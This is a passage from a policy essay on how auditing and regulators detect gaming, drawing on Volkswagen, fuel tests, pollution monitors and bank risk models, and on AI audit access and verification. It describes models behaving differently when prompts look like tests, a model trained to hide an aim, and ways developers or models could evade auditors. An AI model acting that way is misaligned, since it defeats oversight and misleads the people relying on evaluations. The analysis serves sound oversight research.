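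Later proposals mostly follow this model. In California, two bills were introduced in 2025. Senate Bill 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, with the power to withdraw the designation. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. Measures like these increase the penalty for auditors who are caught, which would make refusing a bad client more attractive in the invented example at the start. But they do little to make detection more likely unless someone also repeats part of the auditor's work, and clients who can choose among licensed auditors can still pick the most lenient one.

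The EU's AI Act takes the choice of assessor away from providers in one narrow area. A provider whose biometric system needs an outside assessment may normally choose any notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment. This creates a different risk, since one part of the state then judges a product that another part wants to use.

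Benjamin Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and having regulators publish users' complaints about certified firms. Publishing complaints would be cheap, but it would have the same weakness as New York's reliance on complaints. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers, journalists and civil society groups to conduct audits alongside official ones. These auditors have no client to please, but they need funding and usually have much less access to the system.

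### Whether assigned auditors know enough

An auditor who has worked with a firm for years knows where its data come from, which tests its engineers distrust and whom to ask. An assigned newcomer may miss a problem that the previous auditor would have spotted, or waste the firm's time with basic questions. This objection to assigning auditors is stronger for AI than for pollution, because Gujarat's pollution auditors needed only about three days a year at each plant.

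Duflo and colleagues accept the point for complex work such as financial auditing, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Suppose an auditor needs 20 days to learn how an AI developer works, and then 10 days for each yearly audit. Assigning a new auditor every year would take 30 days of work a year, while three-year assignments would average about 17. An outgoing auditor could reduce the learning time further by giving its working papers to its successor. A regulator could also draw at random only from auditors who know the type of system, so that a specialist in medical images would not be assigned to audit a credit-scoring system.

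Research by Max Bazerman and colleagues, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Long assignments create some of that closeness, even if the client can't end them. Backchecks therefore matter more on long assignments, because auditors may not notice that they have grown too trusting.

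## How gaming was detected in earlier regulation

Engineers revealed Gujarat's false pollution readings by measuring the same plants again. Researchers and regulators have uncovered gaming elsewhere similarly, by comparing a firm's official evidence with evidence that the firm did not produce. This comparison is often inexpensive, but in several cases nobody made it for years.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

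Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs. A laboratory runs the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesels passed this test from the 2009 model year onwards. Each year the EPA also retests a few dozen cars already in use, and it found no problem in those checks either.

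The researchers who found the problem were looking for clean cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that diesels in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. CAFEE, West Virginia University's engine research centre, says the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible (CAFEE, 2019). CAFEE won the contract, which was worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

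In spring 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the test routes and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. A fault was unlikely to explain the difference, because the team had scanned the cars for fault codes. The team had also driven them with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones.

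CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* identifies the third car as a BMW X5. It stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills, so a high reading on the road doesn't prove cheating. The Volkswagens stood out because their emissions were low in the laboratory but high almost everywhere else. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars.

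Volkswagen accepted a statement of facts about its emissions cheating in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. In 2006, its supervisors realised that the company could not design a diesel that would meet the new American limits and also sell well. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published test sequence. The car met the limit during a test but controlled its emissions much less on the road. A later version also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. The laboratory tests themselves were accurate, so even an unannounced inspection of the laboratory would have found nothing wrong.

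The researchers presented their findings publicly in spring 2014, with the EPA attending. CARB then asked Volkswagen for an explanation and ran more tests. Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. CARB's questions became more specific, and US regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted using a "defeat device" on 3 September, almost 16 months after the team submitted its report. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that employees kept deleting files after the admission. The company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

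Regulators learned much less when they only asked questions. In early 2015 CARB asked whether the larger 3-litre diesels made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had the same problem. Audi employees said no on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November Audi conceded that these cars also contained a defeat device.

Europe was already preparing on-road tests when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and all but one of the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on such tests. Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass tests both on public roads and in the laboratory. The road test at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and the rules later became stricter. Roadside measurements suggest that diesels approved under the road test emit much less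 NOx than those approved shortly before it. But the test covers only limited ranges of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a manufacturer can still tune a car to do well within those ranges.

A regulator could test an AI model twice in a similar way. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 2% of test prompts. The regulator sends the model 500 different prompts through an ordinary customer account and gets harmful answers to 9%. Chance could easily move that figure by 2.5 percentage points in either direction, but not by seven. The regulator's prompts may be harder, so it should also run the developer's prompts through the same account. It would need to know which version of the model it was testing, and the developer must not be able to recognise the account. Even then, a gap would not prove intent, because a language model may, without being programmed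 to, behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### Records kept for another purpose

Carmakers also made official fuel-consumption figures in Europe unreliable, and they didn't need secret software to do it. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared the figures with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they bought fuel, so the records showed how much fuel each car really used. The final data covered 266,000 drivers and about 24 million purchases.

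Researchers detected gaming of the EU's carbon limits for cars by comparing official fuel consumption with actual consumption. If a car's official figure is 4 litres per 100 kilometres and it actually uses 6, the gap is 50%. The average gap was about 12% among cars released in the late 1990s. After the EU announced limits in 2007 that depended on the official figures, the gap rose steeply, to almost 55% for cars released in 2014, and it grew for all ten brands compared. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy under the new policy was false.

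The testing rules left carmakers a lot of freedom. Media and industry accounts describe testers taping over seams in the bodywork, removing mirrors and overinflating tyres. Carmakers also funded the outside laboratories that ran the tests. The fuel records can't show how much each trick contributed.

The original 12% gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption is weak evidence of gaming, since real traffic differs from a laboratory test and drivers mistype their odometer readings. The increase in the gap is much stronger evidence, because it persisted when Reynaert and Sallee compared different releases of the same model and adjusted for when and how far people drove. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, but this was at least as true at the start, so it doesn't explain the increase.

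Car buyers may have benefited. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, carmakers passed on part of what they saved by gaming, and the lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate figures. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon, at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion a year across Europe. Buyers who gain from gaming have little reason to complain about it. The same is true of a bank that uses a cheap credit score whose errors mostly hurt applicants.

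Many organisations keep records that could be used like the fuel cards. Hospitals, for instance, record each patient's final diagnosis, from which a regulator could work out how often the chest X-ray software missed a collapsed lung. The regulator would need several years of these records, the software's version number for each image, and legal permission to use patients' data.

### Satellites above the monitors

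Chinese power plants send hourly pollution readings to public websites. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite data. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, so the study used 35 plants that each had at least half the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

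| Where the plants were | Change in the plants' own readings | Change in the satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Most areas (new limit 200) | Down 28% | Down 19% |
| Key regions (new limit 50) | Down 40% | No detectable change |

(The table converts the paper's figures, which are in log points, to ordinary percentages.)

The two sources agree fairly well where the new limit was easier to meet, which makes the mismatch in the key regions suspicious. Missing data add to the suspicion, because plants in the key regions sometimes stopped sending data for a few weeks, saying their pollution controls were not working properly, and reported much better compliance afterward. Plants also had a reason to cheat, because the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

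Falsification is not the only possible explanation, because a plant could have moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case every reading would be true. The result for key regions also rests on only 190 monthly observations, the equivalent of about seven plants. Falsification can't have been universal, because nearly half the plants in those regions still reported readings above the limit in June 2016.

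In the United States, official readings of particle pollution misled regulators even though they were probably accurate. Many monitors sampled the air only one day in six, and the EPA published the dates before each year began. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare sampled and unsampled days. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unsampled days. The gap was over 7% when a county's average for the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and it almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

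Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so an innocent cause is hard to think of. The gap also closed when a monitor retired, and Zou found none around monitors that ran every day. Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaches the standard, seem to have played a part. On days when the monitors were on, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing, an industry that often has spare capacity, also tended to have larger gaps.

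The EPA had sampled air pollution on intermittent schedules for decades before anyone could check the days in between. Where sampling took place every third day, pollution did not clearly differ between sampled and unsampled days, although Zou found signs that people could game that schedule too.

These counties behaved somewhat like the simulated lender that told the truth only in audited rounds, although they did clean the air when the monitors were on. An AI firm could similarly assign extra human reviewers whenever an auditor was sampling its decisions. To detect this, a regulator would need records from outside the firm's control that cover both sampled and unsampled days, such as the logs of banks that use its software.

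Whoever keeps that record must also be independent. In China, outside companies run cities' air monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, finds that measured pollution drops around the time a city signs other contracts with the company that runs its monitors.

### Banks that rate the same loan

A risk estimate is harder to check than a sulphur reading, because nobody can observe the true probability of an event that may never happen. Bank regulators have faced this problem since the Basel II rules of 2004, which let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. If a bank estimates that a borrower is less likely to default, it can hold less capital against the loan. For example, if a loan of 100 normally requires 8 of capital, an estimate that cuts the loan's risk weight by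 a third reduces the requirement to about 5.3.

Several banks often share one large loan, so each has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 banks reported to US regulators between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. Estimates differed between banks by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

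A single low estimate is weak evidence of gaming, because that bank may know something the others don't. Banks with little capital may also just be less cautious. Plosser and Santos tested this second explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time, and found that its estimates still moved with its capital. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they set on loans they arranged, which suggests that they priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The bias was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

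Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied German banks that assessed some loans with their own models and others under standard rules. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that even for the same firm in the same year, the banks reported lower risk on loans under their own models yet charged higher interest on them. Reported default risk was also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate. Honest modelling error would not explain why the banks charged more for the loans they called safer, though it could explain the low risk estimates.

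Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is probably innocent. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely varying estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the rest.

Banks' estimates of their own risk are the closest case in older regulation to self-assessed AI risk. Banks and AI developers both estimate risks that they understand better than the regulator does, and both face lighter requirements if their estimates are low. A manager who lowers a likelihood score from 4 to 3 to avoid a board review has much the same motive as a bank that is short of capital.

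AI developers normally rate only their own models, so regulators can't compare their ratings as they can when several banks rate the same loan. But many deployers use the same system. When the EU's high-risk rules apply, every bank that uses the same credit score will have to assess how the score affects applicants' rights. If nine banks rate the risk of wrongful refusal high and one rates it low, the authority can ask the tenth why. That bank may have a good reason, such as having different customers or better human review.

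For frontier models, a regulator could give every developer the same test results for an invented model and ask for a risk rating. Britain's financial regulator did something similar with a hypothetical set of loans. A developer might rate the invented model honestly, because that rating has no consequences, and still be lenient with its own. The regulator could then ask the developer why similar test results had led to different ratings.

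As with the interest rates, a regulator can also check what a firm does when its own money is at stake. If a developer tells the regulator that its model rarely gives dangerous medical advice but refuses to accept any liability for medical use, the regulator has reason to investigate. The refusal doesn't prove the claim false, because a cautious lawyer might exclude liability even for a safe model.

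Plosser and Santos warn that when regulators compare banks, each bank may start to report what it expects the others to report. If AI regulators questioned only the outliers, firms could avoid scrutiny by settling on the same favorable rating.

### Statistical traces

Official records sometimes contain patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce. The Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and the leaked reports on Delve's customers were nearly identical.

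Gaps in monitoring data can also suggest gaming. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments in the United States skip air monitoring when they expect pollution to get worse. They checked whether monitors shut down when the government issued pollution alerts, which are based on its own forecasts and so show what officials expected. They tried this first on one monitor in Jersey City and then on more than 1,300 across the country, and found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

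An AI regulator could apply the same test to a lender's decision logs. Suppose the logging system was down on about 7% of ordinary days (20 of 300) but on 30% of days when the lender's software warned of unusual results (12 of 40). The lender may have switched it off on those days, or heavy traffic may have caused both the warnings and the outages. The regulator could check the second explanation by seeing whether logging also went down more often on busy days without a warning.

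To find such traces, a regulator needs the underlying records, including the gaps, preferably from many firms in the same format. A yearly summary would hide the 12 missing days. Deciding whom to inspect this way takes little work, but the method works less well once firms know about it. An auditor who knows that the regulator looks for readings just below the limit can invent readings that are more spread out.

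### Insiders

Volkswagen insiders knew why its cars performed as they did in the road measurements. Engineers objected to the defeat device in autumn 2006. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 two other supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software, and employees raised concerns again before the company added the steering-wheel check. These objections stayed inside the company, and nobody told US regulators until August 2015, almost nine years after the first objections. By then the measurements had made the company's explanations hard to believe.

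An insider can save a regulator a lot of searching. If an engineer reports that a company tested one model and released another, the regulator knows which two versions to compare. It also needs to secure the records before anyone deletes them. The regulator still has to make the comparison because insiders can be mistaken or have a grievance. DeepDelver's allegations, for example, are disputed, and outsiders have had to judge them largely from documents.

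People are more likely to come forward if they won't lose their jobs for it. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who work on the most serious risks and report them to the authorities. An engineer at a company that sells hiring software would have to rely on other laws.

### Using these methods on AI

All of these cases involve gaming that somebody detected, so they are weak evidence of how common gaming is. The published record could look the same whether investigators find nine schemes in ten or only one in ten. It probably also overrepresents gaming that leaves a physical trace. Detection also depends partly on luck, and Volkswagen might have escaped for longer if the ICCT had chosen three different cars.

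Many AI harms also have no obvious direct measurement comparable to a tailpipe test or a satellite reading. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of the people its model rejects and see how many repay, at the cost of some bad loans. Nobody could run such an experiment on the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and these events are too rare for regulators to calculate anything like a default rate. For such risks, regulators would have to rely more on repeated tests, comparisons between assessors, and information from insiders.

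| Method | What it requires | Earlier case | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second measurement | Access to the product as sold | Volkswagen's diesels on the road | Rerunning safety tests through an ordinary customer account |
| Records kept for another purpose | Several years of data and permission to use them | Dutch fuel cards | Hospital diagnoses set against the software's results |
| Source outside the firm's control | Data on monitored and unmonitored days | Satellite data on sulphur and particulates | Customers' own logs of the system's decisions |
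| Comparison across firms | Several assessments of the same thing | Banks that share a loan | Risk ratings from several users of one system |
| Statistical traces | Underlying records, including gaps | Monitors that shut down during pollution alerts | Logs that stop when results look bad |
| Insiders | Legal protection and a regulator able to act | The Volkswagen employee who told CARB | Engineers who know which version the firm tested |

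## What auditors may see, and when they look

Anyone with an ordinary customer account can rerun a developer's safety tests, but they see only how the model answers. An auditor who wants to know what the developer left out of its report has to ask the developer for access. What the auditor learns then depends on how much the developer agrees to show and whether it knows the date of the audit.

### Levels of access

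Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why auditors need to do more than query a model. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only enter prompts and study the answers. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. An auditor who gets only a summary document has very limited outside-the-box access.

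Queries are a weak tool because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains three particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000, in the right order. There are a trillion possible three-word sequences, so an auditor who tries 100,000 of them at random has a one in ten million chance of finding the right one.

An auditor with black-box access also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a chatbot doesn't give weapons advice when asked, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. Someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can also adjust the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

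An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent comes back.

Casper and colleagues show which techniques each kind of access allows, but not that auditors with more access find more faults. Researchers at Anthropic tested this on a small scale in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. The result fits the argument for more access, but four teams are too few to settle the matter.

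| What the auditor gets | Paper compliance it can expose | Paper compliance it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | An impact assessment first drafted after the release | Invented test results that agree with the rest of the file |
| Queries to the model | A report of refusals that the released model doesn't make | A model adjusted to pass the auditor's usual questions |
| Weights and internal calculations | A dangerous ability that training has hidden but not removed | A report that gives only the best of twelve test runs |
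| Training data, logs and staff | The eleven runs missing from the report | Runs that the firm deleted and nobody mentions |

More access isn't always more useful. An auditor of the software that looks for collapsed lungs would learn more about missed cases by running 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses through it than by studying its weights. In 2021 Google went further and told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable when the auditor knows which failure to look for, but much weaker when a developer may have hidden one.

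Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little if the auditor could only ask questions. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a standard way of doing this, with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can give, but a buyer who sees "level 3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a rating of the company's safety.

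### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks, required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its access was mostly outside-the-box.

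The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as requiring Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other inputs.

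Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

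Access to unreleased models affected what could be concluded about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less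 than two".

The public sentence was accurate only in the narrow sense that 1.97 is less than 2. It suggested a comfortable distance from the threshold, which the company thought it might already have passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since people often drop qualifications when they shorten a long report. But readers of the public version could not have known that this qualification existed.

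METR could do less when it relied more on documents. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. An auditor can therefore recognise a weak argument from documents, but METR needed the company's data to estimate how much research had really accelerated.

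### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

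Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would show others how to do it. But a company protecting an ordinary commercial advantage would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material poses that risk and how much is only commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

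An outside reader can conclude that people who did not work for Anthropic saw a lot of its internal data and mostly agreed on a factor of about two. The reader can also apply that factor to the company's published threshold, as Cotra did. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, and she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

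Readers can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. But METR described in general terms every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so the gaps are not a sign of some worse secret. If METR had not had the right to do this, readers could not have told a complete report from a heavily cut one.

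Even deep access depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR mostly saw records that Anthropic had produced. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. METR warned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

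### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An auditor can spend months on a model that customers never use. The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file containing the model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string. The auditor can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the model, and later use it to check whether a file is the one they audited.

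But a fingerprint identifies only a file. The company could keep the audited file, show it whenever the auditor asks, and answer customers with another model. To rule this out, the auditor has to connect the fingerprint to the answers customers receive, and can do this in a few ways.

A proof of computation lets an auditor check that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the model's weights. The company first commits to a fixed set of weights. When the auditor picks an answer, the company produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated it from the given prompt. In 2024 a system called zkLLM generated such proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. A model normally answers in seconds, so proving every answer would be impractical. Proving 100 randomly chosen answers would take up to 25 hours of computing at that speed, and the largest models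 would take far longer.

Secure hardware takes much less computing power. A special chip measures the software and weights it loads, then signs the result with a secret key that the company is not supposed to be able to read. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the company being audited often has physical control of the machine. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with such control could extract secret keys from supposedly secure servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

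An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also compare its answers with those that customers get. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the auditor sends each prompt many times and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tried this on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some of those services may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference isn't proof of deceit. The test costs little and needs no cooperation from the service, but if the model's weights aren't public, the developer would have to give the auditor the reference copy.

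A company can also change a product's behaviour without altering the weights, by editing the model's standing instructions or switching off a filter. The fingerprint should therefore cover the instructions and filters too. It will then change often, sometimes for good reasons such as a security fix, and the auditor will need an explanation for each change.

### Inspections of hospitals and workplaces

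Timing can change what an auditor observes even with complete access. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, inspects them without notice, but staff know about an inspection once it starts. In 2017 Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared elderly and disabled patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using records from 1,984 hospitals.

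Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspections died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The patients were similar in both periods. When the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, only about 0.5% of the shuffles produced a fall that large.

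The most likely explanation is that staff were more careful while inspectors were in the building. The study could not identify what they did differently, and other measures of patient safety, such as rates of certain complications, did not clearly change. Mortality was higher again after the inspectors left, which is worrying for an auditor. Even an unannounced inspection measured the hospital at its best, because staff could change how they worked as soon as it began.

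Workplace inspections seem to have had a more lasting effect. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

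Random selection makes this good evidence that the inspections themselves reduced injuries. It doesn't show how much surprise contributed, because the study had no announced inspections for comparison. The regulator could also impose fines and order repairs. A guard fitted to a saw still protects people after the inspector leaves, while extra attention on a hospital ward may fade much faster. An AI auditor who wants a lasting result should therefore ask for changes that stay in place, such as a release system that blocks any model without a completed safety test.

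### Surprise when software changes every week

A yearly audit of software that changes weekly covers one version out of about 52. A surprise visit helps only a little, because the company can still behave well while the auditor is there. But a software auditor, unlike a hospital inspector, can also inspect last month. If the company has to keep every version it released, with its fingerprint, test results and logs, the auditor can choose past weeks at random and check versions the company can't improve because customers have already used them.

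If a company skipped its safety tests in eight of the year's 52 weeks, an auditor who examines six random weeks has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the eight. As in the simulation of audit schedules, this works only if the company doesn't know which weeks will be examined before it writes its records. The company must also give the fingerprints and test results to someone else each week, or it could fill in the missing weeks later.

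To test the current version, the auditor can send prompts through customer accounts at irregular times, so that the firm can't tell when it is being inspected. Human review is harder to sample secretly. If a lender's staff check the refusals that its software recommends, the auditor could add a few invented applications with obvious errors to the queue. The lender's management would have to agree to such tests without knowing the dates, and the invented applications should be clearly identifiable before any money is paid out.

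Random checks should not replace a check before a risky release, because they may come after the harm has happened. Reviews can also come too late if they are published slowly. METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks would have contained more than seven months of progress at the old rate. The models had changed by the time the review appeared, though its findings could still inform the next report.

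### What access costs

A developer that opens its records to auditors takes a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

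Auditors can reduce this risk by leaving the secrets on the company's systems. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any test they like on a model but can't copy its weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar arrangement, in which six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and the company can still require some redactions. This keeps data on the premises, but a company can usually see what people do on computers it manages, so it may learn what the auditors are investigating before they have finished.

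Trade secrets justify some redactions in a public report, but not necessarily in a confidential one. A regulator could receive the full text and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so giving the full text to a few officials with secure systems is easier to defend than giving it to a large committee.

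An auditor may also come to depend on its access to a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, which removes the most obvious financial conflict of interest. But Anthropic let METR use its models for free in this work, and METR says several developers have provided access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An organisation whose reputation depends on what it sees inside these companies has a reason to avoid losing access.

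There is no sign that this softened METR's findings about Anthropic. METR criticised the February report in May, received deeper access in August and criticised the next report in November. That reflects well on both organisations. But a company that objected to criticism might never have invited METR in, leaving the public with no review to read.

A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on goodwill. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that dislikes the result can't end the arrangement. But it can answer requests slowly and literally, whereas a willing company may point out records that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. Brinsa writes that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, and a legal demand might well have produced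 less.

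## What legal weight a certificate carries

A certificate's legal effect can have little to do with how thorough the audit was. A court may ignore a certificate from an auditor who had full access, while one from an auditor who read only documents may end a lawsuit. A certificate may have no legal effect, count as evidence that the firm took reasonable care, or give the firm a presumption or safe harbour. The less this protection depends on the work behind the certificate, the more attractive a cheap certificate with little work behind it becomes.

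### One accident under three rules

Suppose a firm that sells chest X-ray software to hospitals holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The software misses a collapsed lung on an image from a portable scanner. The patient waits six hours, suffers lasting harm and sues the firm for negligence.

If the certificate has no legal effect, the court looks only at what the firm did, such as how it tested the software on portable scanners. If the certificate is evidence of care, the firm can present it, and the patient can reply that the auditor never measured the software's accuracy. If the certificate creates a presumption of care, the court assumes the firm was careful unless she proves otherwise, which she must do mostly from records the firm holds. Under a full safe harbour, the certificate defeats her claim.

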